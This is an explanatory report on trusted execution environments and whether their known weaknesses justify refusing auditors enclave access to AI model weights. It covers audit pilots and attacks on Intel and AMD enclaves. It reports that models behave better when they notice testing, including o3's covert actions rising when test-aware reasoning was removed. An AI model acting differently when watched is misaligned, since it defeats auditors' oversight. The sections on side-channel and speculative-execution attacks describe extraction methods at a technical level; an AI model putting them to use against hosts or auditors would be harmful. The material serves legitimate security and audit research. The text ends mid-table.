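# Attacks on trusted execution environments and whether they justify refusing auditors enclave access to AI model weights

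## What does a trusted execution environment promise to protect?

A trusted execution environment (TEE), or enclave, is a hardware-protected area of a computer whose contents even the computer's operator should not be able to read or alter. Intel, AMD and Nvidia build TEEs into their server chips. Cloud companies rent them to customers who want to process secrets on machines they don't own, which is called confidential computing.

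An AI model's weights are one such secret. They are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone who copies them can run the model. Developers of proprietary models guard their weights closely, which is a problem for outside auditors because some of their tests need access to the model's internals. In principle, an enclave solves this by running the auditor's test code on the developer's weights inside the protected area. The auditor gets the results but never holds a copy of the weights. The first pilots of this arrangement ran in 2026.

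Security researchers have repeatedly broken Intel's and AMD's trusted execution environments. Many of the attacks fall outside what the manufacturers promised to protect against, so whether a developer can fairly cite them as a reason to refuse an audit depends partly on what was promised.

### The gap that enclaves close

Disk encryption protects files in storage, and protocols such as TLS, which secures websites, protect data crossing a network. But a conventional program has to decrypt its data before it can compute on it, which leaves the data readable in main memory. On a cloud server, the hypervisor, the software that divides one physical machine into many virtual ones, can read and change all of that data. Asad, McClurg and Woodhead (2026), in *AMD SEV-SNP*, a technical primer, note that cloud companies have responded with background checks, access audits and network segmentation.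 These measures restrain staff but do not change what the hypervisor can do.

An enclave is meant to stop the host from seeing or tampering with what the enclave computes. The host is all the software and firmware outside the enclave that run the server, including the hypervisor and the BIOS that starts the machine. It still schedules work and allocates memory.

Part of this is isolation, which the processor enforces through access checks. AMD's SEV-SNP runs a whole virtual machine as an enclave (a confidential virtual machine). The hardware keeps a table with one entry for every 4-kilobyte page of memory, recording which virtual machine owns the page and at what address that machine expects to find it. If the enclave writes a secret at address A and the hypervisor then points A at a different page, the processor looks up the new page on the next read, finds that the enclave never accepted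 it, and raises an exception. The enclave should then shut itself down. Two earlier generations of AMD's technology encrypted memory but lacked the table, so they couldn't prevent this swap, which the hypervisor could make without decrypting anything.

Encryption protects data that leaves the chip. An engine in the memory controller encrypts everything sent to the memory modules, while data in the processor's caches stays unencrypted. On AMD chips, each confidential virtual machine has its own key, which a small separate security processor generates and the hypervisor has no access to. On Intel's older SGX, all enclaves on a machine share one memory key, and only the access checks keep them apart.

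### One attestation, step by step

These protections are useful only if the customer can verify that they are switched on. A dishonest host could run the customer's software on an ordinary server and claim that it runs in an enclave. Attestation addresses this problem. The hardware signs a statement that a remote party can use to check which software runs in an enclave and on what kind of chip. Asad and colleagues describe the procedure for SEV-SNP in detail. A model owner who wants to send weights to a server under someone else's control would use it as follows.

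The owner first computes the expected measurement, a cryptographic hash of the exact software image that will run in the enclave. The build has to be reproducible down to the byte, because even a different timestamp in one file changes the hash.

The host then launches the image, and the chip's security processor measures it independently, page by page. For each page, it computes a new hash from the previous result, a hash of the page's contents, and the page's address, type and access permissions. Because each hash depends on the one before, changing a single byte or loading the same pages in another order changes the final value. In a typical launch, the measurement covers the firmware, the operating system kernel, the initial file system, the kernel's start-up options and the processor's starting state. It does not cover anything the enclave loads later, such as a disk it mounts or code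 it downloads.

Once running, the enclave generates a fresh key pair for a TLS connection and requests a report from the security processor. The enclave fills the request's 64 bytes of custom data with a hash of its new public key and a random number the owner has just sent. The key ties the report to this connection, and the random number shows that the report isn't a replay of an earlier one.

The security processor signs the roughly one-kilobyte report with the chip's attestation key. AMD chips derive this key from the firmware version and secrets fused into the silicon at manufacture, so each chip has its own key, and a firmware update produces a new one.

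The owner now needs to know that the signing key belongs to a real AMD chip. AMD publishes a certificate for the key. A second AMD key, specific to the processor family, signs that certificate, and AMD's root key signs the second key's certificate. The owner verifies these signatures up to a copy of the root certificate that they already hold, and checks AMD's revocation list. If the owner instead fetched the root certificate over the network during the check, an attacker could substitute a fake.

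A valid signature proves only that genuine AMD hardware produced the report, so the owner must also check its contents. The measurement must equal the precomputed one, debugging must be off, the firmware must be no older than the oldest version the owner accepts, and the 64 bytes must match the connection's key and the random number. Up to this point, the host has held only an encrypted file of the weights. If every check passes, the owner releases the key that decrypts them, sending it over the connection that ends inside the enclave.

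Intel's chain has an extra link. In TDX, Intel's technology for confidential virtual machines, the processor first produces a report that only software on the same machine can check. An SGX enclave called the quoting enclave checks the report and signs it so that other machines can verify it. A second SGX enclave certifies the quoting enclave's key with a device-specific key for which Intel publishes a certificate. Under this arrangement, which Intel's white paper on TDX describes, the attestation of a TDX virtual machine depends on secrets that two small SGX enclaves hold on the same server.

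Key release depends heavily on a one-kilobyte attestation report. The report identifies the software but doesn't show that it is safe. An image with a back door still gets an accurate measurement, so someone has to inspect the code beforehand. The report can also identify the chip, but it has no field for the building the chip is in or for who can open the case.

### Four products

Four technologies matter for AI audits. *CCX* (2026), a paper on running SGX programs on Arm chips, dates the first description of SGX to 2013 and the first SGX processors to 2015. *SEV-SNP Overview*, a set of AMD slides by Singh, dates the first SEV processors to 2017 and the first with SEV-SNP to 2021. The entry for Nvidia follows the company's own product description, *Confidential AI Solutions*.

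| Technology | What runs inside | What the hardware protects | Arrival |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intel SGX | Part of one application | The enclave's code and data in memory | 2015 on client chips; a large-memory server version in 2021 |
| Intel TDX | A whole virtual machine | Memory, processor registers and address translation | 2023, with fourth-generation Xeon |
| AMD SEV-SNP | A whole virtual machine | Memory and registers, plus detection of tampering by the hypervisor | 2021, with third-generation EPYC |
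| Nvidia GPU confidential computing | Work on the graphics processor | GPU execution, memory and registers, and so the model and its prompts | 2023, with the H100; later on Blackwell and Rubin |

The Nvidia version depends on a confidential virtual machine on the server's Intel or AMD processor, so it inherits any flaws in that virtual machine.

### From megabytes to a terabyte

The first SGX chips protected very little memory. *Leaking Queries On Secure Stream Processing Systems* (2025) reports experiments on one that protected 128 megabytes. A program could use about 90 megabytes of that, and SGX's own bookkeeping took up the rest.

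Some of that bookkeeping provided freshness, a strong guarantee that memory returns the latest value written and not an older one. It used a tree of counters in which every write to a block of memory advanced that block's counter, higher counters covered the lower ones, and the topmost stayed on the chip, where no outsider could reach them. If an attacker recorded an old block and put it back later, the block would no longer match its counter and the attack would fail. The counter was also an input to the encryption, so writing the same data twice produced two different ciphertexts.

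The tree did not scale, as Johnson, Makaram and colleagues (2025) explain in *Supporting Intel SGX on Multi-Package Platforms*, a paper that Intel first released in March 2021. Each extra level multiplies the memory the tree can cover by eight, but the processor has to fetch the levels from memory too, which already slowed programs that used a lot of protected memory. Going from 128 megabytes to a terabyte, a factor of 8,192, would require five more levels. Bookkeeping would use roughly 300 gigabytes of the terabyte if its share of memory stayed the same. By then, customers wanted to put entire applications into enclaves, not just a password vault. Intel removed the tree, leaving a small delay on each memory access for the encryption itself.

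Without the tree, servers lost both of the properties it had supplied. First, their memory encryption is now deterministic. Intel and AMD use standard modes of the AES cipher in which the ciphertext depends only on the key, the data and the physical address. The same data therefore looks identical each time it is written to the same address, though it looks different at different addresses. AMD acknowledges this about SEV in its guidance for programmers, and Intel (2026) calls the method a "codebook" in a technical paper on memory protection.

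The processor encrypts memory in blocks of 16 bytes, and someone watching one block over time can build a dictionary of the ciphertexts that appear there. The watcher cannot decrypt a block directly. But if a program keeps a yes-or-no flag in an otherwise unchanging block, only two ciphertexts appear, and the watcher sees every switch between them. Anyone who learns which ciphertext means "yes" can read the flag from then on. Intel advises programmers to mix fresh random data into sensitive blocks on every write, which takes extra storage. Adding random data only once makes the dictionary bigger but doesn't prevent the attack.

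Intel and AMD have since tried to stop host software from collecting ciphertext. On Intel's TDX, a hypervisor that reads an enclave's memory gets a fixed pattern instead, and newer AMD chips have an optional feature for the same purpose, called ciphertext hiding. Neither measure stops a device attached to the wires between processor and memory from collecting the ciphertext that travels over them.

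The second loss was freshness, and servers again have substitutes that hold against software. On server SGX, a spare bit in the error-correcting memory marks each line that an enclave wrote. Ordinary software that reads such a line gets a dummy value, and if an enclave detects that ordinary software has overwritten one of its lines, the processor disables SGX. Firmware also checks at start-up that no two enclave addresses lead to the same physical memory. AMD's page table does a comparable job for SEV-SNP. TDX can add a 28-bit authentication code to each line of memory, which catches most crude tampering but not replay by someone with physical access, because the attacker restores an old line together with its old code and the two still match.

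Intel's engineers disclosed these limits. The table in Johnson and colleagues marks the server version "No" for both integrity and replay protection against hardware attacks, and a footnote limits the remaining promise of confidentiality to an adversary who sees the ciphertext only once. In *TEE.fail*, Chuang, Seto and colleagues say the change raised protected memory from 512 megabytes to a terabyte, and they call it a step back from the client chips. The trade was defensible for the customer Intel had in mind, a cloud tenant worried about the hypervisor and the people who administer it, but it looks much worse when the person to keep out can open the server.

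The manufacturers also cannot reverse the decision on chips already sold. Intel told Chuang and colleagues that no microcode update can change the memory encryption engine. *TEE Anchor* (2026) reaches the same conclusion about hardware and adds that Intel has discontinued, partly for performance reasons, the client version of SGX, the version whose encryption varied with every write.

### What the manufacturers exclude

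In the white paper that introduced SEV-SNP, AMD (2020) assumes that the BIOS, the hypervisor, device drivers and other virtual machines are malicious and may be working together. Earlier SEV generations had assumed a "benign but vulnerable" hypervisor, one that might contain bugs but was not trying to attack its guests.

The same paper lists what SEV-SNP leaves out. SEV-SNP doesn't guarantee availability, because a host can always refuse to run an enclave. It does protect against cold-boot attacks, in which a thief removes the memory chips and reads them elsewhere, because the thief gets only ciphertext. Attacks on the memory bus while the machine is running are out of scope, on the grounds that they are very complex and need a lot of local access and resources.

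AMD also does not promise to protect against most side channels, which are indirect signs of secret data such as timing or cache use. An enclave shares caches and other circuitry with the host, and the hardware does not stop the host from observing how the enclave's activity affects them. AMD leaves it to programmers to write sensitive code so that its memory accesses do not depend on secrets. Programmers of cryptographic libraries do this, but it would be hard to do for all the software a large AI model needs to run. The white paper also excludes protection against fingerprinting, which is working out which program an enclave is running, on the grounds that the data is usually more sensitive than the code.

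Intel's position is similar but less clear. The Intel white paper on TDX names two adversaries. The first is hostile system software, together with the administrators who run it, and the second is an insider, such as a technician, who connects to the memory bus. The paper offers only limited defences against the second and says that TDX does not stop physical replay of memory, yet its summary table lists TDX as preventing hardware attacks from extracting plaintext. Intel's 2026 technical paper downgrades confidentiality protection against physical attack to "Partial". It also concedes that one of the protections against hostile software can give a host more precise side-channel information from the cache, down to a single 64-byte line, and refers programmers to Intel's guidance. Google's security review of TDX 1.5 excluded leaks of memory access patterns.

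Nvidia makes the same exclusion for physical attacks as AMD and Intel, according to the news article *New physical attacks are quickly diluting secure enclave defenses* (2025), which complains that none of the three companies makes the exclusion prominent. The complaint seems fair, because enclaves have a reputation for protecting against more than their specifications promise. For example, RAND's *Confidential Computing, Secure Enclaves, and Attestation*, part of a security guide for AI, repeats one vendor's assurance that enclaves are "tamper-proof against physical access", which AMD's and Intel's own documents contradict.

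The companies have kept to these limits even after researchers published attacks. In 2025, researchers showed that they could read secrets off the memory bus of current servers. AMD responded in *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) that it would not provide a mitigation, because physical attacks are out of scope. SecurityWeek reported that Intel gave the same answer. In *TDXRay*, a bulletin on a side-channel study of Intel's TDX, AMD likewise classed the techniques as known and outside the SEV-SNP threat model.

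AMD may be starting to protect against more kinds of attack. Its current firmware checks at start-up for memory addresses that secretly overlap and records the result in the attestation report. AMD's list of features by processor generation also includes "Physical & Side Channel Attack Mitigations" for the EPYC 9006 series, but model owners can place little reliance on that entry until AMD says which attacks it covers.

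As Asad and colleagues observe, the company that runs the hypervisor usually also owns the building. SEV-SNP's current exclusions therefore put whoever rents the enclave in an odd position, because they don't have to trust that company at all as an operator of software but must trust it not to attach anything to the running machine.

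## How would an auditor work on a model inside an enclave, and who could attack it?

An ordinary cloud customer has one secret to protect from the host that runs the machine. An enclave audit involves two secrets, the developer's weights and the auditor's tests. The developer and the auditor each want to hide theirs from the other and from the host, though in some arrangements one of them is the host.

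### Why chat access is not enough

Most outside evaluators can send a model prompts and read its answers, sometimes along with its written reasoning. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) calls this black-box access and defines two deeper levels.

Grey-box access adds a limited view of the model's internals. The evaluator can see the probability the model gives to each possible next token (a word or part of one) and some of its activations, the intermediate numbers it computes while producing an answer. The evaluator can also fine-tune the model (train it further) on their own data. With white-box access, the evaluator can read all the activations and alter them, and can see the gradients, which a training program uses to adjust each weight. The evaluator can also fine-tune the model with a custom loss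 function, the formula used to score it during training.

Evaluators often use "white-box" for both of the deeper levels of access, as in Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026). This broad sense suits enclave audits, where the practical difference is between sending prompts and working on the model's internals.

Auditors want to fine-tune a model because safety training may teach it to refuse dangerous questions without removing the knowledge needed to answer them. Fine-tuning the model on suitable examples gives auditors a better estimate of the most harm it could do. According to Charnock and colleagues, black-box methods have also proved unreliable at finding backdoors and jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's safeguards).

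Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, adds that some models notice when they are being tested and behave better. In an experiment with OpenAI's o3, researchers deleted the parts of the model's reasoning that mentioned a possible test, and its rate of covert actions rose from 13.2% to 24.2%. A model may also notice a test without writing it down. Anthropic probed the activations of its Mythos Preview model and found unspoken awareness of testing 6.5% of the time and expressed awareness 0.8% of the time. An auditor with only a chat window could not have run either experiment, because the first required editing the model's reasoning and the second required reading its activations.

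*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) reports that outside auditors rarely get this kind of access, and that the developer decides when they do. Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) says that by September 2026 key AI companies had committed to letting outside evaluators see their operations, but this is different from letting them run code on the weights. European rules may push developers to give more access. Charnock and colleagues believe that grey-box access matches what the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI calls "the state of the art", and that white-box access matches its "more innovative" standard.

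Developers have reasons to hold back. Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert (2026), in *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, a Google-funded report for the British defence think tank RUSI, sort the dangers into seven categories:

- theft of the model
- reconstruction of its capabilities
- manipulation of the model
- bypassing of its safeguards
- accidental exposure
- stolen credentials
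- access that outlasts the audit

An enclave helps most against theft and accidental exposure. It does little about an auditor who learns how to defeat a model's safeguards and then lets the method leak, because the auditor still knows the method after the audit ends.

A developer could instead keep the weights on its own servers and offer deeper access through a special programming interface (API), which Charnock and colleagues recommend as one safeguard. But the developer would then see every prompt and training example the auditor uses. If those later end up in training data, the model will score well because it has already seen the test. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) cites a study by Xu and colleagues (2024) that found strong evidence of benchmark leakage in roughly half of 31 models. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation*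 (2025) argues that an audit has to protect both sides, and that existing methods serve evaluators especially badly. An enclave is attractive because it could hide the tests from the developer by the same means that hide the weights from the auditor.

### An audit that includes fine-tuning

Trask and colleagues describe a seven-step procedure for running private tests on a private model. In their pilot, they only sent prompts, but the steps extend to fine-tuning. An auditor could test, for example, whether a model that refuses questions about dangerous biology would answer them well after a little retraining.

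The developer and the auditor first agree on what the auditor will run and what may leave the enclave. The developer supplies a mock model, which has the same interface as the real one but made-up contents. The auditor writes and debugs the training script on the mock model, without using the real weights.

One side then launches the enclave and pays for it. This lets that side switch the enclave off but gives it no other privilege. The software image contains an operating system with remote login disabled, drivers for the GPU, and PySyft, an open-source program from the non-profit OpenMined that controls which code may run on which data.

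The developer and the auditor each request an attestation and check it themselves, so neither has to take the other's word. The measurement covers PySyft but not the audit code, which arrives after launch, so both sides rely on PySyft to reject any code they have not both approved.

The code review comes next. It is awkward because each side's code may contain trade secrets. The developer's inference code (the program that runs the model) reveals how the model is built, and the auditor's scripts reveal how the test works. Trask and colleagues let each side hide parts of its code. Software inside the enclave checks that the hidden parts call only functions from an agreed list, such as the addition and multiplication routines of a public machine-learning library, none of which can access the network. The reviewer can't read the hidden lines but knows they only do arithmetic. Training is mostly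 arithmetic, so a fine-tuning script should fit such a list fairly well. However, hidden arithmetic could still encode secrets in a result that both sides have agreed to release.

Once both sides approve the code, the developer sends the encrypted weights to the enclave, and the auditor sends the training examples and test questions the same way. Trask and colleagues have the parties upload everything before approving the code, whereas an earlier trial, in 2024, moved the secrets only after approval. Approving first is safer for the developer because its weights are never in an enclave with code it has not reviewed.

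The enclave now trains the model and runs the tests. Fine-tuning produces a second set of weights, which contains nearly everything in the developer's model and may also contain traces of the auditor's examples. In this audit, the second set would be more dangerous than the original because the training was meant to undo the model's refusals. Neither the developer nor the auditor can safely take it out of the enclave, so the enclave has to destroy it.

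Only the agreed results leave the enclave, perhaps one score from before the fine-tuning and one from after. The enclave then shuts down, and the key that encrypted its memory is lost. An auditor who wanted to study activations outside the enclave would need to export far more data, and the two sides would have to agree on a limit.

Fine-tuning rarely works on the first attempt. The auditor looks at how the training went, changes a setting and tries again. Each change to the code could need a new approval. The two sides could reduce the delay by approving a range of settings in advance. Otherwise the reviews would use up some of the little time that auditors get. Charnock and colleagues note that outside evaluators had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5, whereas the EU code treats 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations.

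### What the pilots and prototypes did

OpenMined ran the first trial in 2024 with staff from Anthropic and the UK's AI Safety Institute (AISI, since renamed the AI Security Institute). *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation* (Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues) describes it as a test of the approval process. The trial used GPT-2, a small public model, in place of Anthropic's weights, and five rows of a public biology dataset in place of AISI's secret tests. The enclave combined AMD's SEV-SNP with an Nvidia H100 GPU in Microsoft's Azure cloud, and was used only to run prompts through the model.

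The whole exercise took 28 minutes and 3 seconds with everyone on one call. Moving the files, running the model and returning the result took 1 minute and 11 seconds, and people spent the rest reading and approving things. The outside researcher could see the model's architecture, which a developer with a secret architecture would not accept.

According to the same account, the parties had to trust whoever ran the service that checks attestations, but not the cloud provider. In the trial, Nvidia and Microsoft ran those services. Microsoft was also the cloud provider, so the parties still relied on it to vouch for its own machine. Anyone can run such a service, and an audit with real secrets would need someone other than the host to run it.

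Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues at the University of Cambridge built a more complete system on Amazon's Nitro Enclaves, described in *Attestable Audits* (2025). They tested Llama-3.1-8B, an open model, with 500 prompts from each of three public benchmarks. This audit, too, was limited to running prompts. Their main addition is a public record of the result. The enclave signs a statement that ties hashes of the model, the test code and the test data to the score, and publishes it in a log. If the developer later serves the model from an enclave too, a customer can check that the model answering them is the one that was audited. Without that check, a developer could submit a well-behaved model for audit and sell a different one.

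The costs were high because Nitro had no GPU and the model ran on ordinary processors.

| Set-up | Price per 100,000 tokens | Tokens per second |
|---|---|---|
| Enclave, no GPU | $5.80 | 1.84 |
| Same number of processor cores, no enclave | $2.61 | 2.04 |
| GPU, no enclave | $0.12 | 202 |

Schnabl and colleagues summarise this as 2.2 times the cost of processor inference and 21.7 times the cost of GPU inference. But the second figure compares an ordinary processor with a GPU. By their own prices, the enclave cost about 48 times as much as the GPU. They also had to compress the model to fit, and it scored 51.4% on a general-knowledge test, against 58.9% for the uncompressed version. They expected an enclave with a GPU to reduce the overhead to as little as fivefold, and later measurements were much lower than that.

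Schnabl and colleagues' threat model covers attackers on the network and attackers who control the machine, including ones who copy its memory, roll it back to an earlier state or exploit side channels. They rely on isolation and memory encryption to defend against attackers who control the machine. That is more protection than AMD or Intel promise for SEV-SNP and TDX, which the researchers name as alternative platforms. Nitro also differs in that Amazon both makes the enclave technology and runs the cloud, so a user has to trust one company in both roles.

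The first test with real secrets on both sides came in August 2026. AVERI, a non-profit that works on AI auditing, and then Singapore's AI Safety Institute each tested Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. AVERI used prompts that MLCommons, an industry benchmarking group, had never shown to any model. The prompts covered subjects such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks and self-harm. The Singapore institute used private prompts meant to draw out content that would be harmful in Singapore. The enclave was an Intel TDX virtual machine with one H100 in Google's cloud. OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* reports that the evaluators could not see the weights and that Google DeepMind could see neither the prompts nor the responses. AVERI's staff judged the responses themselves, so the responses left the enclave, encrypted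 for AVERI.

The auditors in this test again had only black-box access, through prompts, but with better secrecy. Google DeepMind's announcement, *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026), presents the test mainly as a defence against the questions reaching models in advance.

Trask and colleagues write that the company running the computer and the company that made the chip would have to collude to break the enclave's guarantees. They add that a cloud provider who physically inspected the memory could not recover the data. The 2025 attacks on the memory bus, which needed no help from a chip maker, show that both statements are too strong.

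Trask and colleagues also disclose ways in which the pilot fell short of its design. Google's inference code used proprietary components, and rewriting it to use public ones was too much work, so neither AVERI nor the automatic check could inspect all the code. AVERI knowingly accepted this. Outsiders could read the source code of the enclave's operating system but could not rebuild an identical copy, because each build takes a private signing key as an input. Google's own services signed and verified the attestation report. AVERI therefore had to trust Google a good deal, although the set-up still kept the prompts out of ordinary logs, from which they might have accidentally ended up in training data.

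So far, researchers have done white-box work inside an enclave only on a model whose weights are public. *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations* (Tlaie and Farrell, 2025) argued that auditors need to see model internals and that safeguards could make this acceptable. Tlaie then built a prototype at Pour Demain, a Brussels think tank. The prototype ran GLM-5.1, an open model with about 744 billion parameters, on eight Nvidia H200 GPUs, and used vllm-lens, a tool from the UK's AISI, to copy out activations as the model ran. Tinfoil, which supplied the enclave platform, published an account of the work in *Auditing a frontier model without seeing its weights* (McCann-Sayles and Verma, 2026).

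The reported overhead of confidential computing is 33 to 38% with the tool attached. The lower figure, 33.4%, is for GLM-5.1, and the higher one seems to come from another model in the same comparison. Without the tool, the overhead on GLM-5.1 was 6.7%.

The difference comes from the link between the processor and the GPU. The processor normally sends the GPU hundreds of instructions for each token. To save time, the serving software records the sequence once and replays it on the GPU with a single instruction. The tool that copies activations is a set of small Python programs on the processor. A replay would skip these programs, so the tool turns recording off. Every instruction then crosses the link separately, and in confidential mode each crossing involves encryption. McCann-Sayles and Verma think that turning recording off only for the layers under study would recover some of the loss.

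Most of the slowdown occurs even without the enclave. In the other model's test, with confidential mode off, attaching the tool lengthened a run from 0.445 to 1.567 seconds, a factor of about 3.5. A developer's objection that deep audits are slow therefore applies more to the tools than to the enclave.

Pour Demain's design assumes that developer and auditor distrust each other, and it restricts and monitors everything the auditor exports. It would also let auditors steer the model by altering its activations, study which of its specialised sub-networks handle which inputs, and compute gradients with respect to the input, but it does not list fine-tuning. *Securing deep third-party frontier AI evaluations* proposes a system with the same main parts and also treats the evaluator extracting the model as the central risk. It offers the evaluator analytical signals without the raw weights and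 limits what can leave the enclave. It calls the underlying confidential-computing technology "production-ready", which fits the measured speeds, but it does not address the past attacks that have broken it.

No project has yet put white-box work and a secret model in the same enclave. The auditors of Gemini, whose weights were secret, only sent prompts, and Pour Demain read the internals of GLM-5.1, which anyone can download. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes a gap between the secure audit infrastructure that is possible and what is in use. For a developer deciding whether to grant access, the most important part of that gap is the lack of white-box work on a secret model. The next attempt may come in Europe. OpenMined's *Enabling Better AI Audits with Privacy-Enhancing Technologies* (2026), the programme of a November event in Brussels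 with officials from the EU's AI Office, includes a proposal for a European pilot. The programme also advertises an overhead of 5 to 7%, which matches Pour Demain's figure for plain inference, not its figure for reading internals.

### Whose building holds the server

The audit server could be in the developer's building, in a cloud company's data centre, or on the premises of the auditor or a government. Its location determines who can attack the enclave from outside. Location has less effect on who can attack it from inside, because the developer still writes the inference code, the auditor still writes the tests, and both use an operating system and drivers that other companies usually supply.

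| Placement | Who holds the hardware | Who controls the host | What the developer fears | What the auditor fears |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's building | Developer | Developer | The auditor's code or results carry weights out | The developer reads the tests or fakes the results |
| Cloud company's data centre | Cloud company | Cloud company | Cloud staff or intruders copy the weights; the auditor's code leaks them | Cloud staff or intruders copy the tests; the developer's code leaks them |
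| Auditor's or government's premises | Auditor or government | Auditor or government | The auditor, a rogue employee or a spy breaks into the machine and copies the weights | The developer's code smuggles the tests out |

If the enclave runs in the developer's own building, the developer could attack it through the host. The developer already has the weights, but it could steal the auditor's tests or try to alter the results, for instance by having the machine report a good score for a test that it never ran. The enclave mostly protects the auditor, who is the likelier victim if it fails. The developer's worry is the auditor's code, which runs next to the weights with the developer's consent. Memory encryption does not restrain that code, because the code is supposed to read the memory.

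The Gemini pilot belongs in this category because the commercial cloud it ran in was Google's own. It shows that a developer will let outsiders' private tests run on its weights on its own machines, but it is weak evidence about whether a developer would, or should, send those weights to someone else's machine.

Using a cloud company independent of both sides as the host is closest to the situation the chip makers designed for, and such a company has no obvious interest in the outcome of the audit. The cloud company is the host whether the developer or the auditor pays, because the customer only rents a virtual machine and the cloud company controls everything underneath it. The developer has to consider a dishonest administrator, a technician with access to the racks, and hackers who have taken over the cloud's management software. The auditor has the same worries about the tests, and also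 that the cloud company might favour the developer, which is a reasonable suspicion if the developer is one of its largest customers or the cloud company has invested in it.

Hospitals already face a similar problem. Mitchell (2026), in *Google Cloud & MLCommons launch secure MedPerf tests*, reports that MedPerf, a benchmarking platform for medical AI, now tests companies' models on patient data in Google's cloud enclaves without exposing the data or the model code. There too, two organisations with separate secrets use a machine that belongs to a third.

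On the auditor's premises, the enclave mainly protects the weights from the auditor, who owns the machine. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, and the start-up Mithril Security built a proof of concept for a comparable case, in which a company leases a valuable confidential model to a customer it does not trust. The auditor can install any hypervisor, restart the machine as often as it likes and open the case with nobody watching. The collusion argument from the Gemini pilot is weakest here, because it assumes that the company running the computer needs the chip maker's help to see inside the enclave. An owner with time and privacy can attach equipment to the memory bus instead.

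Even if the auditor is honest, someone else could steal the weights. A developer may trust a small non-profit not to steal its weights but doubt that the non-profit could keep a foreign intelligence service out of its server room. Hurel and colleagues include state-sponsored actors among the threats that come with evaluator access. A government laboratory may guard its building far better, but a developer might reasonably suspect that the government itself would like a copy.

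Governments have their own reason to want to host the server. Isaac and colleagues say secrecy matters most for cybersecurity tests and tests by government bodies, and a government with classified questions about weapons may be unwilling to send them to a server in a private company's building, however well an enclave encrypts them. If the server is in the government's own building, the government can disconnect it from the network and inspect everything that leaves it. That protects the questions from the developer's code even if the enclave fails, but it leaves the developer's weights on a machine that the government controls.

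## What can a malicious host learn from Intel enclaves?

A host can attack an Intel enclave with software alone in three main ways. It can watch which parts of memory the enclave uses and interrupt it at chosen moments, collect data that the processor leaves behind by mistake, or corrupt the processor's arithmetic by lowering its voltage. None of these methods requires physical access to the server, so an intruder who takes over the hypervisor remotely can do as much with them as a dishonest employee can.

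Researchers developed all three methods against SGX. Watching memory use still works on TDX, Intel's current product, and Intel mostly leaves that problem to the developers of the enclave's software. Intel has fixed the known leaks from the other two methods.

### Watching pages and counting instructions

The host still manages an enclave's memory page by page, and it can mark a page as unavailable. When the enclave next needs that page, the processor interrupts the enclave and the host learns which page it needed. By repeating this, the host can record the order in which the enclave uses its pages. Xu, Cui and Peinado described this in 2015 and named it a controlled-channel attack.

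*Closing the Intel TDX Page Fault Side Channel*, a post on the forum of the blockchain research group Flashbots, repeats an earlier, simple example. A program greets men with one function and women with another, and the two functions are on different memory pages. The host makes both pages unavailable and learns the user's sex from which page the enclave tries to access, without reading any data.

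Tracking page accesses gives the host only a rough picture, because a page can hold about a thousand instructions. SGX-Step, a free research tool released in 2017, gives a much more detailed picture by using the processor's timer to interrupt an SGX enclave after every instruction. The timer is normally too imprecise for this, so the tool first slows the enclave's next instruction to give the interrupt more time to arrive. The host can then count how many instructions run between one page access and the next, though it doesn't see what each instruction does.

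The instruction count is enough to defeat a badly written password check. Suppose a program compares a guess with a secret 16-byte code, one byte at a time, and stops at the first wrong byte. The program executes a few more instructions when the first byte is correct. The host can therefore find each byte separately, in at most 4,096 guesses, while blind guessing could take 2<sup>128</sup>.

The host controls the timer and the page tables on every SGX chip, so Intel had no single bug to fix. It responded with AEX-Notify, which Constable, Van Bulck and colleagues (2023) designed at Intel and three universities. After each interrupt, the enclave first runs a short routine that fetches the code and data the program's next instruction needs. That instruction then finishes too quickly for the timer to interrupt it reliably. The routine also adds a delay at random, so that the host can't tell whether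 an interrupt landed in the routine or in the real program. Enclave developers have to turn this protection on themselves.

Dutly, Groschupp and colleagues (2025), in *AEX-NStep*, got around AEX-Notify on machines with hyperthreading, which lets two programs share one processor core. They ran their own program beside the enclave and measured how much the enclave slowed it down. From this they could tell which interrupts had hit the protective routine and ignore them. They could no longer stop the enclave after exactly one instruction every time, and in one benchmark they managed it 45% of the time, but averaging over many runs was enough to repeat the password attack. A related method extracted a private signing key from an SGX enclave with AEX-Notify switched on. The researchers reported the attack to Intel and concluded that AEX-Notify is unsuitable where hyperthreading is on.

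### Data left behind in the processor

Processors save time by starting instructions before they know whether those instructions are allowed. If a check fails, the processor discards the results, but the work can leave traces in the cache. Speculative-execution attacks exploit these traces, and Foreshadow (2018) was the most damaging of them to SGX.

Foreshadow showed how attackers could get around the dummy value that SGX returns to outside software. If they marked the page as unavailable, the processor stopped translating the address before it reached SGX's own check. It briefly continued with whatever unencrypted data its innermost cache held for that address, and the attackers' code used the secret byte to choose one of 256 entries in its own table. The processor then cancelled these operations, but the chosen entry stayed in the cache. The attackers timed a read of each entry, and the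 fast one revealed the byte. Repeating this let them read an enclave's memory.

Researchers used an attack on SGX to steal the attestation key from Intel's quoting enclave. At the time, SGX signed attestations with a group scheme that hid which chip had signed. An attacker with one stolen key could therefore forge attestations for fake enclaves that appeared to come from any machine in a large group.

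SGAxe (2020) again stole attestation keys, this time from machines that had Intel's Foreshadow patches, by reading small buffers that data passes through on its way out of the cache. ÆPIC Leak (2022) exploited a design bug and did not depend on speculation. On affected chips, a host that read unused parts of the interrupt controller's registers got stale data from the caches. Downfall (2023) used an instruction that gathers scattered values from memory, which could leak the contents of registers that other programs had used. Intel warned that its fix could slow some programs by up to 50%.

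| Attack | Affected chips | What researchers extracted | Intel's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Foreshadow (2018) | Sixth- to eighth-generation Core | Enclave memory, including attestation keys | Microcode that clears the innermost cache when an enclave stops; new keys; later a hardware fix |
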